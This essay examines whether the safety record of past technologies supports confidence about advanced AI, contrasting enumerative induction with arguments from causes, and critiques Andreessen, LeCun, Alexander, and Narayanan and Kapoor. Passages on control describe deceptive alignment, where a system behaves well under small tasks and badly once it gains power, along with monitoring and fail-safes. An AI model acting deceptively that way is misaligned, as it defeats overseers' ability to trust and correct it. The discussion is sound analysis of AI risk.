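# Enumerative and mechanism-based induction from the safety of past technologies to advanced AI

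## Two ways to reason from a safety record

Induction is reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones. Much of ordinary knowledge depends on it, from the expectation that food will nourish us to the melting points in a chemistry textbook. People also use it to argue about advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds capable people at most intellectual work and can act on its own for long periods. Gunpowder, steam, electricity, industrial chemistry, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering have not caused a global catastrophe, whatever harm they have done. Many people infer from this safety record that advanced AI will probably not cause one either.

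People can reason from a safety record in two ways. In enumerative induction, they infer that the next case will be like the past ones because the past ones were all alike. In mechanism-based induction, they infer this because whatever caused the past pattern is still at work. People who appeal to the safety record seldom say which inference they are making, but the same evidence can undermine one inference without undermining the other.

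### The arguments in premise form

The counting version runs:

1. Technologies 1 to n caused no global catastrophe.
2. Advanced AI is a technology.
3. Therefore advanced AI will probably cause no global catastrophe.

The causal version runs:

1. Technologies 1 to n caused no global catastrophe because of M.
2. M will hold for advanced AI.
3. Therefore advanced AI will probably cause no global catastrophe.

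M stands for the causal process that kept a technology's harms from becoming catastrophic. There are three main candidates. The first is human control, meaning that people ran the technology and could stop it or decline to use it. The second is slow diffusion, meaning that the technology spread gradually enough for people to adapt before it was widely used. The third is correctable failure, meaning that people survived the technology's failures, noticed and understood them, and fixed them before they recurred on a catastrophic scale. M could be any one of these or a combination, and it may have differed between technologies such as dynamite and antibiotics.

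Critics of the counting version can accept most of its premises and still reject the inference, because nothing in the premises explains why the next technology should resemble the last. In the causal version the inference is fairly secure, so the argument depends mainly on whether its premises are true. One is a claim about history that historians could contest, and the other is a forecast about AI. If M will not hold for advanced AI, the causal argument no longer supports its conclusion. Critics sometimes forget that this alone does not make catastrophe likely, because an AI system might be harmless for some other reason.

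In practice, writers mix enumerative and mechanism-based reasoning. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a magazine essay, surveys a century of predictions that industrial technology would destroy civilization, through aerial bombing, fallout, overpopulation, pollution and now AI, and observes that civilization is still here. This is enumerative reasoning, though it counts failed predictions rather than technologies. For pollution, the essay also gives a cause: engineers developed air scrubbers and better landfills, and most wealthy countries required such improvements during the 1970s. This explanation of why the smog cleared leaves open whether anything similar would work on AI. The essay grants that the reasoning behind each prediction of doom deserves separate evaluation.

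An argument similar to the counting version, but on a smaller scale, appears in work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an updated language model. Companies have used two earlier versions safely for over a year, and the new version meets or exceeds their scores on safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too. The paper classes this as inductive reasoning and warns that confidence in it depends on how well the test conditions represent and cover the conditions of use. The argument is somewhat better than a bare count because the benchmark scores are at least a check that the new model resembles the old ones.

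### What counts as a global catastrophe

In both arguments, a global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Ordinary accidents are not counterexamples to the safety record, even though cars have killed millions of people and factories burn down every year. "Safe" therefore has a narrow meaning, and a sensible government might still restrict a technology that is safe in this sense.

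Other writers set different thresholds. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, reports that the term has no single precise definition. The thresholds it lists include 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, proposed by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, and a tenth of the world's population, used by the Global Challenges Foundation.

The choice of threshold matters to premise 1. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, far more than the 10-million threshold but well under a threshold near a tenth of humanity. Palladium puts the toll at about seven percent of Europe's population, and closer to forty percent in the worst-hit regions, roughly the same as in the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Someone who adopts the lower threshold and blames the war on industrial weapons has to give up the safety record altogether. With the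 higher threshold, the record stands, but it shows only that the very worst outcomes were avoided.

The clause about prospects covers disasters that leave survivors. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, human extinction, and finds it wrong in at least two ways. Writers on the subject commonly include a collapse from which humanity never recovers, even if some people survive.

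### Bismuth and wax

In *A System of Logic*, the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill described simple enumeration as the habit of treating as a general truth whatever holds in every instance one knows. His stock example of its failure was the belief that all swans are white. Europeans had seen only white swans for thousands of years before they met black ones. Mill stressed that their earlier experience was genuine, even though the conclusion they drew from it was false.

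Yet a single case is sometimes enough to support a general conclusion. Mill noted that when a chemist announces the properties of a newly discovered substance, other chemists accept that those properties hold everywhere, and repeat the experiment only to check that the first chemist did it properly. By contrast, all the black crows anyone has ever seen would not outweigh one reliable witness who had seen a gray crow in an unexplored region. Mill wrote that whoever could explain why one instance is sometimes enough for a complete induction, while a great many agreeing instances with no known exception sometimes do so little to establish one, "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients".

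Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the form "some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's". The first is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, therefore all samples of bismuth do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, therefore all samples of wax do. Chemists rely on the bismuth inference so routinely that textbooks print the melting point after measurements on a few samples, but nobody should rely on the wax inference.

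Samples of bismuth all melt at the same temperature because they are the same element, whereas "wax" is a generic name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons that melt at different temperatures. More samples of wax may not help, since a thousand candles from one factory may all melt at the same temperature and the next factory may use another blend. Norton concludes that facts about the subject matter justify an induction, and that the form of the inference alone never does. Even samples of the same element do not always share a melting point. Sulfur, he notes, has several solid forms that melt at different temperatures.

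Mill's partial answer was similar. He thought people were right to find a black swan more believable than the men Pliny reported, with heads beneath their shoulders, because experience had already shown that animals vary more in color than in basic anatomy. So we can also learn from past experience which kinds of regularity to trust. Mill then recommended eliminative induction, a more searching method than enumeration. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive science* explains, an investigator using this method lists possible causes, compares cases, and strikes causes off until only the actual one remains. The causal version of the argument about AI descends from this method and has the same weakness, that the true cause may be missing from the list.

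### Grue and projectable properties

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that a pattern, however long, does not determine how it will continue, so the length and variety of the safety record do not by themselves set it apart from the swans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives the example that a piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, while a man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is a third son. The two generalizations have the same grammar, but only the one about copper gains support from its instances.

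Goodman then built a harder case using the word "grue" and some future date t. A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. No emerald has to change color. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis implies that an emerald nobody examines before t is green, and the second implies that it is blue.

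Nobody expects the next emerald to be blue. Green is projectable, meaning that its past instances support predictions about new ones, and grue is not, but the difference is hard to explain. Goodman argued that it can't simply be that the definition of grue mentions a date, because a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". His own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Other philosophers proposed restricting induction to natural kinds, the divisions that exist in nature. Norton objects in his later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, that natural kinds are often characterized as the terms that support induction, which makes the advice circular.

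The same book gives a real example from chemistry in which two descriptions of the same sample support different inferences. A grain of table salt may be a perfect cube. No chemist would infer that all salt crystals are perfect cubes, and salt can form octahedra when urea is present. But the grain also belongs to what crystallographers call the cubic system, meaning it has three perpendicular axes of equal length, and that property does carry over to other salt crystals. It took crystallographers generations to find a description that could be generalized from one crystal to the rest.

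### "Safe" and "safe while people operate it"

One can construct a pair of hypotheses like Goodman's about technology. The first, "safe", is that no technology causes a global catastrophe. The second, "safe while people operate it", is that no technology causes one as long as people run it, but a sufficiently powerful technology that runs itself does. People have operated the technologies in the record, at least in the broad sense of starting them, supervising them and deciding what they were for, so both hypotheses fit every past case. They have different implications for an autonomous system, which is what advanced AI would be.

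A little probability makes the tie exact. Write S for "safe", W for "safe while people operate it", and E for the record of n technologies without a catastrophe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives

P(S | E) / P(W | E) = [P(S) / P(W)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | W)].

The record is certain under either hypothesis, so P(E | S) and P(E | W) both equal 1, as does the last fraction. The record therefore leaves a person's odds of S over W unchanged, whether n is ten or ten thousand.

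The number of past technologies still matters when S is compared with a more pessimistic hypothesis, D, on which every new technology has an independent one-in-ten chance of causing a global catastrophe. Under D, the probability of a clean record across n technologies is 0.9 to the power n. For twenty technologies this is about 0.12, so the record multiplies the odds of S over D by about eight. A long safety record is therefore good evidence against the belief that every new technology carries a random risk of catastrophe, but it is no evidence against the belief that human operation kept past technologies safe.

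Pessimists can misuse this result. *The Guardian vs. Induction*, a 2014 Slate Star Codex blog post, criticized a newspaper article which argued that the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth* was right to forecast a collapse because its curves had matched the data up to then. The post gave a mock forecast of the bear population that also matched the past perfectly and then shot upward. Matching past data did not support the dramatic part of either forecast. The claim "safe until AI arrives" has the same problem, unless there is an independent reason to think that AI's arrival changes something relevant.

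The safety record of technologies that people operated fits both "safe" and "safe while people operate it". *Counterfactuals and Grue* describes a popular answer to Goodman's riddle, which is that an observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, because looking at an emerald doesn't change its color. We can similarly ask whether a technology would have stayed harmless with nobody in charge of it. A plough would have stayed harmless. An untended chemical plant might have poisoned a town, which is terrible but far from global harm. It would be hard to justify confidence that a nuclear arsenal would have stayed harmless if it launched automatically based on sensor readings. "Safe while people operate it" is therefore a more serious rival to "safe" than "grue" is to "green", because human operation makes no difference to the safety of some technologies but may be the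 whole reason others have been safe.

Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, offer a more general reason to care who or what is in control. They compare a 1945 forecast of Halley's Comet's return in 1986 with a 2020 forecast of its return in 2061. Both look forty-one years ahead, and the later one draws on better instruments and a longer record. Even so, they are less confident in the later forecast, because by 2061 many more countries and companies will probably be able to push the comet off course. In their view, events are harder to predict when intelligent action can affect them, and technology keeps increasing the number of such events. Their argument is about predictability and does not show that autonomous systems are dangerous, but it illustrates how a record can grow longer while it loses the condition that made it a good guide, which in this case was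 that nobody could move the comet.

Bismuth's melting point is predictable because all samples share the feature that fixes it. Wax is less predictable because the name covers many different blends. "Technology" covers ploughs, vaccines, warheads and software, which may share some feature that kept all of them from causing a global catastrophe. If they do, and advanced AI shares it too, a fairly short safety record would justify a good deal of confidence. But if they avoided catastrophe for different reasons, even a very long record would reveal little about the next technology.

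## The view that the record itself is evidence

Counting past cases appeals to people partly because it seems to require no theory of why past technologies were safe. Historians may never agree on the reasons, but the outcome has been the same every time, and the alarm beforehand has very often been the same too.

### Andreessen, LeCun and Cowen

The best-known version of this view is in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He claims that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, in which people convince one another that it will destroy the world, society, or both. His examples are electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper warnings about new technologies. Daily Maverick's *We're not all going to die*, a guest essay that welcomed Andreessen's, adds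 typewriters and air travel to the list and calls the clippings "amusing in hindsight".

In an essay his firm a16z published, Andreessen traces the fear of AI back through *Frankenstein* to the myth of Prometheus, and complains that such stories leave out the far greater upside of "most – all?" new technologies. He also mocks the claim that "this time is different", saying it never is, but he is discussing mass unemployment there, not catastrophe. He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a moral panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about.

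Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former AI chief at Meta, makes a similar argument. At the Munk Debate on AI in Toronto in June 2023, he recalled that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers would not be able to breathe at 50 kilometers an hour. His opponent Yoshua Bengio said that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had made the same argument about computers fifty years earlier.

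Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he still considers fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive". French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech technology fair in 2026 he again compared AI to the printing press, and said that anyone who would block AI as too dangerous was being "a medieval obscurantist". He added that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those too. He compares language models to the press because he thinks they spread knowledge rather than generate it, so the comparison weakens as models produce new results.

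In an earlier interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun granted that the printing press had helped people spread misinformation, but thought its benefits so overwhelming that society might want to live with such risks. He also conceded that for people who believe the risk is existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off". This limits what the printing press can show about AI. Its history is evidence about technologies whose worst effects a society can absorb, and the dispute is over whether AI is one of them.

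Comparing AI risk to old fears about technology may persuade audiences. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Von Wendt (2023) thought that LeCun's side had much weaker arguments, but suspected that listeners found its rules of thumb more familiar than technical points about AI. Support for the motion that AI poses an existential threat fell from 67 to 64 percent. The shift may mean nothing, since the voting system broke down and the audience had to vote by email afterward.

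The economist Tyler Cowen gives a better reason for trusting history over argument. He says that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of printing or fossil fuels at the start. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than how a society holds together, so people who reason about AI from scratch grow more pessimistic the longer they go on. If detailed forecasts are unreliable and biased toward disaster, a crude count of how past technologies turned out might well predict better.

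The blogger Scott Alexander quoted Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* and objected that uncertainty is no reason to expect a good outcome. If astronomers spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people wouldn't know what to expect, but they wouldn't conclude that it was harmless. Alexander then offered a count that Cowen might have used: people have made about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none of them killed humanity. He countered with the roughly dozen times that a humanlike species gave rise to a more intelligent one, which in his telling wiped out its predecessor every time. Choosing between the two counts requires a further argument.

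### Three claims about the past

Writers who appeal to history often conflate the claims that most technologies prove safe, that most alarms about technology prove false, and that predictions of doom have always failed. These claims rest on counts of different things. Leaded gasoline poisoned many children, and people worried about it too little, so it is evidence against the first claim but doesn't show how often alarms are false. Predictions of disaster from overpopulation bear only on the third claim, because overpopulation is not a technology.

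The claim about alarms supports less than people suppose. If a smoke detector goes off at random, the noise should not change its owner's estimate of whether the house is on fire. Similarly, if alarms about technology were worthless, the alarm about AI would give us no reason to expect a catastrophe, but we would still need some other reason to expect safety. People usually take that reason from the claim about technologies, without mentioning it.

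Predictions of human extinction have all failed, but nobody would be alive to report a correct one. People living just before an actual extinction could also observe that every such prediction had failed. The same claim is false for predictions of mass death, some of which have come true.

Most past alarms about technology did not predict the end of the world. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains would drive passengers mad. New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires, which were in fact killing people. A list of failed doomsday predictions that includes such fears is long only because it misstates what people feared.

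### Whether "AI is different" can be refuted

AI Policy Takes' *But AI is Different*, a 2026 newsletter post by an unnamed author, is the best recent defense of arguing from the past. It disputes the usual reply to such arguments, that AI is unlike anything before it.

The author gives three exchanges in which a skeptic makes an observation and someone who fears AI answers with a supposition about a system that nobody has built. When the skeptic observes that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the other person replies that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any slave. When the skeptic points out that neither humans nor chimpanzees strictly maximize anything, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so. Finally, the skeptic says that current AI shows no runaway self-improvement because hardware supply limits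 it, and the other person replies that a smarter system would get around the limit.

On this view, people who treat AI as an exception to the historical record base this on their concept of intelligence, not on observed cases. They can reject every reference class because no sample of past cases contains a superintelligence. They can dismiss any bottleneck by assuming that enough intelligence would overcome it. They also describe the future system so vaguely that they can make it differ from past cases in whatever way their argument needs. Evidence from present systems cannot refute them. The author thinks this is why people who know the same facts give probabilities of catastrophe as far apart as 1 percent and 50 percent. Andreessen had made a similar complaint when he asked what would falsify the hypothesis that AI will kill everyone.

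The charge is fair to some people who fear AI. "A smart enough system would find a way" is compatible with any observation. But someone who says that past technologies were safe because people operated them, and that advanced AI will operate itself, has named a difference that others can investigate. They can check whether AI systems run for long periods without supervision, and whether human operators were what averted disaster in past near misses. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, also name a difference. They think history is an unreliable basis for predictions about AI because AI advances too quickly and unpredictably for people to keep adapting as they did before. Evidence about the pace of progress could count against this view.

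The charge of unfalsifiability also applies to skeptics of AI risk. Their claim that advanced AI will be like other technologies is about the same unbuilt system, and present systems cannot refute it either. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with both views, just as the safety record of past technologies is consistent with both the hypothesis that technologies are safe and the hypothesis that they are safe while people operate them.

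The post's most interesting argument is that if people cannot settle the causes of past events, they should do even worse at deducing the effects of something unprecedented. Scholars with full archives still dispute how much the internet added to GDP and what ended slavery. The author quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the factions of the Russian Revolution, which debated intensely but did not anticipate what Patel considers far more relevant to economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and entrepreneurial innovation. Patel wonders whether people who argue about AI today are also asking the wrong questions.

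Scholars' disagreement about the causes of past events is a good reason to distrust long causal stories about AI, including optimistic ones. If they can't agree on what ended slavery, they may not know what kept dangerous technologies in check either. Their disagreement is a weaker reason to trust a count of past technologies that turned out safe. One commenter, a self-described AI agent, objected that forcing an unprecedented system into a reference class is as uncertain as taking it out of one. The author also chose examples already famous for being disputed, but some causal claims are not seriously disputed, such as that vaccination ended smallpox. The author asserts that arguments like "AI is different" have a poor forecasting record, but the post contains no tally of such forecasts.

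Another commenter on AI Policy Takes proposed a compromise. The commenter thought history is a fairly good guide to how AI will spread through the economy but a poor guide to whether it will automate all intellectual work, because it is much clearer how AI could do that than how electricity or television could have. This approach relies on the record of past technologies for the first question and on a known mechanism for the second, which seems more sensible than accepting or rejecting history wholesale.

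### The alarms that are missing from the archive

Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where they were in the Pessimists Archive. His question implies an objection based on survivorship bias, the mistake of treating the cases that passed some filter as if they were all the cases. An old clipping that warns about a technology is amusing only if the technology turned out fine, so a collection of amusing clippings will consist of false alarms no matter how many other alarms were true.

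The length and variety of a collection of false alarms can't be used to work out how often alarms are true, which is what a reader needs to know when someone raises a new one. Suppose people had raised 500 alarms and 400 had proved right. Someone who collected only the false alarms would have 100 clippings. The collection would be exactly the same if people had raised 110 alarms and only 10 had proved right.

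Defenders have a good answer to this objection where global catastrophe is concerned. No technology has caused one, so a collector who leaves out true alarms has none of that kind to leave out. Selective collection distorts the frequency of smaller harms, but survivors of a global catastrophe would know about it whatever the archive included. The objection therefore defeats the archive-based case that most alarms prove false, but does much less damage to the claim that technologies have been safe.

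The record of past technologies looks safe partly because people abandon some designs as too dangerous before they can cause harm. People also act on warnings, which can make a sound warning look mistaken afterward. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that software that stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. They spent years repairing it, little went wrong, and many people remember the episode as a false alarm. Because a clean record partly reflects how well people have responded to warnings, it is a poor reason to ignore a new one.

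A different answer to Jacobs is that technologies did not start out safe. Vehicle engines caught fire until engineers learned to prevent it, and today's safe designs result from that work rather than being lucky survivors. This is true of many machines, but the argument no longer rests on the number of past technologies that turned out safe. It relies on people being able to learn from failures, which can do serious harm. When LeCun described to TIME the decades of careful engineering that made airliners safe, the editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process.

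### Coffee and halibut

In a later essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discussed an online thread whose argument, as he summarized it, was that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe too. He called this the coffeepocalypse argument. He thought that, taken literally, it was no better than arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. But he had heard such arguments so often from intelligent people that he tried to work out what else those people might mean.

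People who treat the record as evidence might mean that most technologies don't go wrong, but the same argument is made from overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They might instead mean that doomsday prophecies have a terrible record. But people feared that overpopulation would kill many people, not everyone, and prophecies of mass death have sometimes come true. Neither reading explains why coffee is used as an example.

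The coffee story may be meant to encourage humility by showing that people who feel sure of a danger can be wrong. Alexander replied that one example refutes only absolute certainty, which few people claim to have. A person who doubts that they will win the lottery need not reconsider on hearing that somebody once won.

The story might instead be meant to remind listeners of other panics they have heard about, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander answered with dangers that people had underestimated, including tobacco, OxyContin and the international tensions before the First World War. Using the reminder properly would require showing that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. He doubted that anyone had shown this, but admitted that insisting on such proof would rule out most ordinary discussion.

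His last attempt treats coffee as one small piece of evidence among many. Similarly, someone who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine may mention that Russia has good tanks, without thinking that tanks alone will decide the war. How strong this evidence is depends on how the speaker found it. It is almost no evidence if the speaker went looking for Russian advantages, because any large army has some, but it would count a little if the speaker had picked an aspect of the war at random. Coffee would also be some evidence if it came from an unbiased survey of past worries, but people who bring it up have usually gone looking for a worry that came to nothing.

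Alexander also applied the test to his own side. He had once liked the AI researcher Stuart Russell's story that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. By that test, the story shows only that one eminent skeptic was wrong once. Alexander also noted that coffee is a poor example even on its own terms, because rulers had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did organize in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

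He rejects the first reading too quickly. His objection that people also misapply the principle to global cooling counts against those people, but not against someone who applies it only to technologies. The essay therefore doesn't refute the claim that technologies have not caused global catastrophes, though coffee is almost no evidence for it.

### What a defender must add

That claim is the only one of the three that can support much of a case for AI's safety, but it is not enough by itself. A defender of the counting argument must add the premises that advanced AI resembles past technologies in the respects that made them safe, and that nothing else we know about advanced AI makes a catastrophe much more likely.

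The premises now support the conclusion, though they make it only probable. A defender needs the second addition because specific knowledge about a case overrides general statistics. Even if most mushrooms in a wood are harmless, someone who recognizes one as a death cap has no reason to think it is safe.

One could defend the premise about resemblance by appealing to ignorance. If we knew of no relevant difference between AI and other technologies, we might reasonably treat it as one drawn at random from them, and Cowen's doubts about forecasting encourage this. But advanced AI would act on its own for long periods, which may be a relevant difference, and being unsure whether it matters doesn't justify assuming that it doesn't.

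The other way to argue from past technologies is to say what made them safe and argue that AI has it too. Andreessen does this when he writes that people own and control AI "like any other technology", and that it has no will of its own because evolution never gave it one. LeCun did the same before the Munk Debate, when he told The Hub, a Canadian outlet, that making AI safe was an engineering problem like making turbojets safe. He added that people would not build superhuman AI if they found they could not make it safe, just as they seriously considered nuclear-powered cars in the 1950s and gave them up as too dangerous. That argument is about how people treat dangerous machines, and it does not depend on his mention of the printing press.

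## The view that the causes of past safety will persist

Andreessen and LeCun mention the causes of past safety only in passing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, base an argument on those causes in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to become far more advanced than it was when they wrote. They claim that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, that its effects on society will take decades to arrive, and that none of this requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They offer this as both a forecast and a recommendation, so the forecast depends partly on people doing what they advise.

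### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to society into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. A jump in methods does not produce an equal jump in the later stages, because firms still have to build products, staff have to change how they work, and legislators may have to change the law. These stages took decades for electricity, computers and the internet. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories around it.

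Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns slow the process further. The authors had earlier surveyed about fifty uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on simple techniques that were decades old. Self-driving cars took over two decades to improve through practice, because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. By contrast, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

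On this account, slow diffusion also gives regulators time to intervene. One of the essay's own examples fits this claim badly. To show why complex models spread slowly, the essay cites a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a medical software company, but hospitals were already using the tool widely when outside researchers measured how badly it performed. It had done well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied on information that depended on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

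### Earning trust and keeping control

In one thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips takes the order literally, seizes control of the world's resources and uses up those that people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would have given such a system so much power. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it. Organizations want a system to perform minor tasks reliably before they give it major ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a basic feature of how organizations adopt technology rather than a lucky accident.

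This would stop a system that misbehaves at every opportunity. It might not stop one that behaves well while its tasks are minor and badly once it has power, a pattern researchers call deceptive alignment. The authors acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. They may be right, but past technologies offer little support for this part of the argument, because a machine such as a boiler works the same way whether or not someone is inspecting it.

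They base their account of control on a distinction between capability and power, accepting that AI's capabilities may keep growing but seeking to limit the power it acquires. They put little faith in having a person approve every action, because either the person approves actions without scrutiny or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They are also skeptical of relying on the AI's training to make it safe. Instead they recommend methods that engineers already use on other systems. Auditors can test an AI system before release and periodically afterward. Monitoring can alert people when it departs from expected behavior. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set threshold, and access rules limit it to the data and tools its task requires.

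All this is easier if AI doesn't greatly outperform people who have their own AI tools. The authors think it won't in most real-world tasks, including forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Steamboats, meatpacking and self-driving cars

Methods of control protect people only if firms use them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that markets often punish unsafe firms, and that regulators can deal with the rest. Their historical cases are American industries of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, including steamboats, meatpacking, mining, garment making and aviation. Firms in these industries competed by skimping on safety because other people bore much of the cost of the resulting harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this kind of competition ends when regulators make firms bear that cost themselves, through inspections, liability or labeling.

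Their modern case is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, had the best safety results and led the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. They think differences in safety helped cause these successes and failures. This is plausible, but the sample is very small, and they leave open how much Tesla, which was also aggressive, will suffer for its approach.

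They also describe how the mechanism failed for social media. Companies neglected the safety of the algorithms that choose what users see, competition from TikTok made this worse, and regulators were slow to act. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still dispute what harm social media has done. The authors expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media, so markets and regulators will protect people only where someone can trace the harm.

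The steamboat matters to Narayanan and Kapoor because it was dangerous and then became safer for a reason, not because it is one more case in a count of safe technologies. When they discuss policy, they also argue that nobody can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe, partly because there is no useful reference class of similar past events, which a count would require.

Even so, they take for granted the important premise that AI is similar enough to past technologies for established patterns such as slow diffusion to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is reasonable for the habits of firms and legislatures, which may not depend much on the technology, but it is harder to justify for the technology itself. In all the industries they cite, accidents were also limited enough that people could write regulations afterward.

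### What the argument leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that they think need a separate analysis. They say nuclear power, which had no arms race, is a better analogy than nuclear weapons for accidents with civilian AI. If so, their argument offers little reassurance about the uses of AI that most resemble nuclear weapons.

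They also describe only what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A reader could accept that AI will most likely develop as they expect and still think there is a 10 percent chance of a global catastrophe.

They use the term "speculative risk" for catastrophic misalignment, in which a system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A speculative risk in this sense need not be small, and people had good reason to keep measuring the asteroid.

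Another limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, the pair argue that this would not lead to superintelligence, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to past patterns of diffusion. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example.

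### Attackers do not wait for adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called the original essay one of the best pieces of writing about AI. He thought it fit the economic evidence. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he contrasted AI with cars, which changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses, and asked what would follow if the essay was wrong and AI began to improve itself.

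In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) set out and answered Thompson's objection. Thompson holds that AI is abnormal even among general-purpose technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee. He cites cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thinks governments may be justified in stopping companies from selling some products.

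The authors reply that they made separate arguments about jobs and misuse. Slow diffusion supports their view of labor markets because employers need products, new ways of working and legal clearance before AI can replace many workers. An attacker needs none of these, so the risk of misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The reply clarifies their position without changing it, since they had already said in 2025 that the main defenses against misuse were measures such as email filters, secure software and controls on dangerous biological materials.

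It still greatly narrows what the diffusion argument can show. AI can put millions of people out of work only if many employers adopt it, so slow adoption limits the damage at any given time. But the damage from a cyberattack depends on the attacker's skill and the target's weakness, so one group with a capable model may be enough, even if no hospital or bank in the country uses AI. Proof that AI is spreading as slowly as electricity did would therefore tell us very little about the danger of misuse.

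Slow diffusion could even increase that danger, because most defenders are organizations. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and should use AI to find their own weaknesses. But their theory implies that such institutions will adopt AI slowly.

They cite another past technology to show that defenders can keep up. Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs to expose its flaws, have for years found far more flaws than people could. Anyone could download these tools, but they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems under test. This is again an argument from a cause. The authors admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. A society can survive a temporary advantage for attackers when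 the worst result is a broken website, but such an advantage would be far more dangerous if the attackers wanted to release a pathogen. The authors note that these attackers would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can tighten controls on materials and equipment now.

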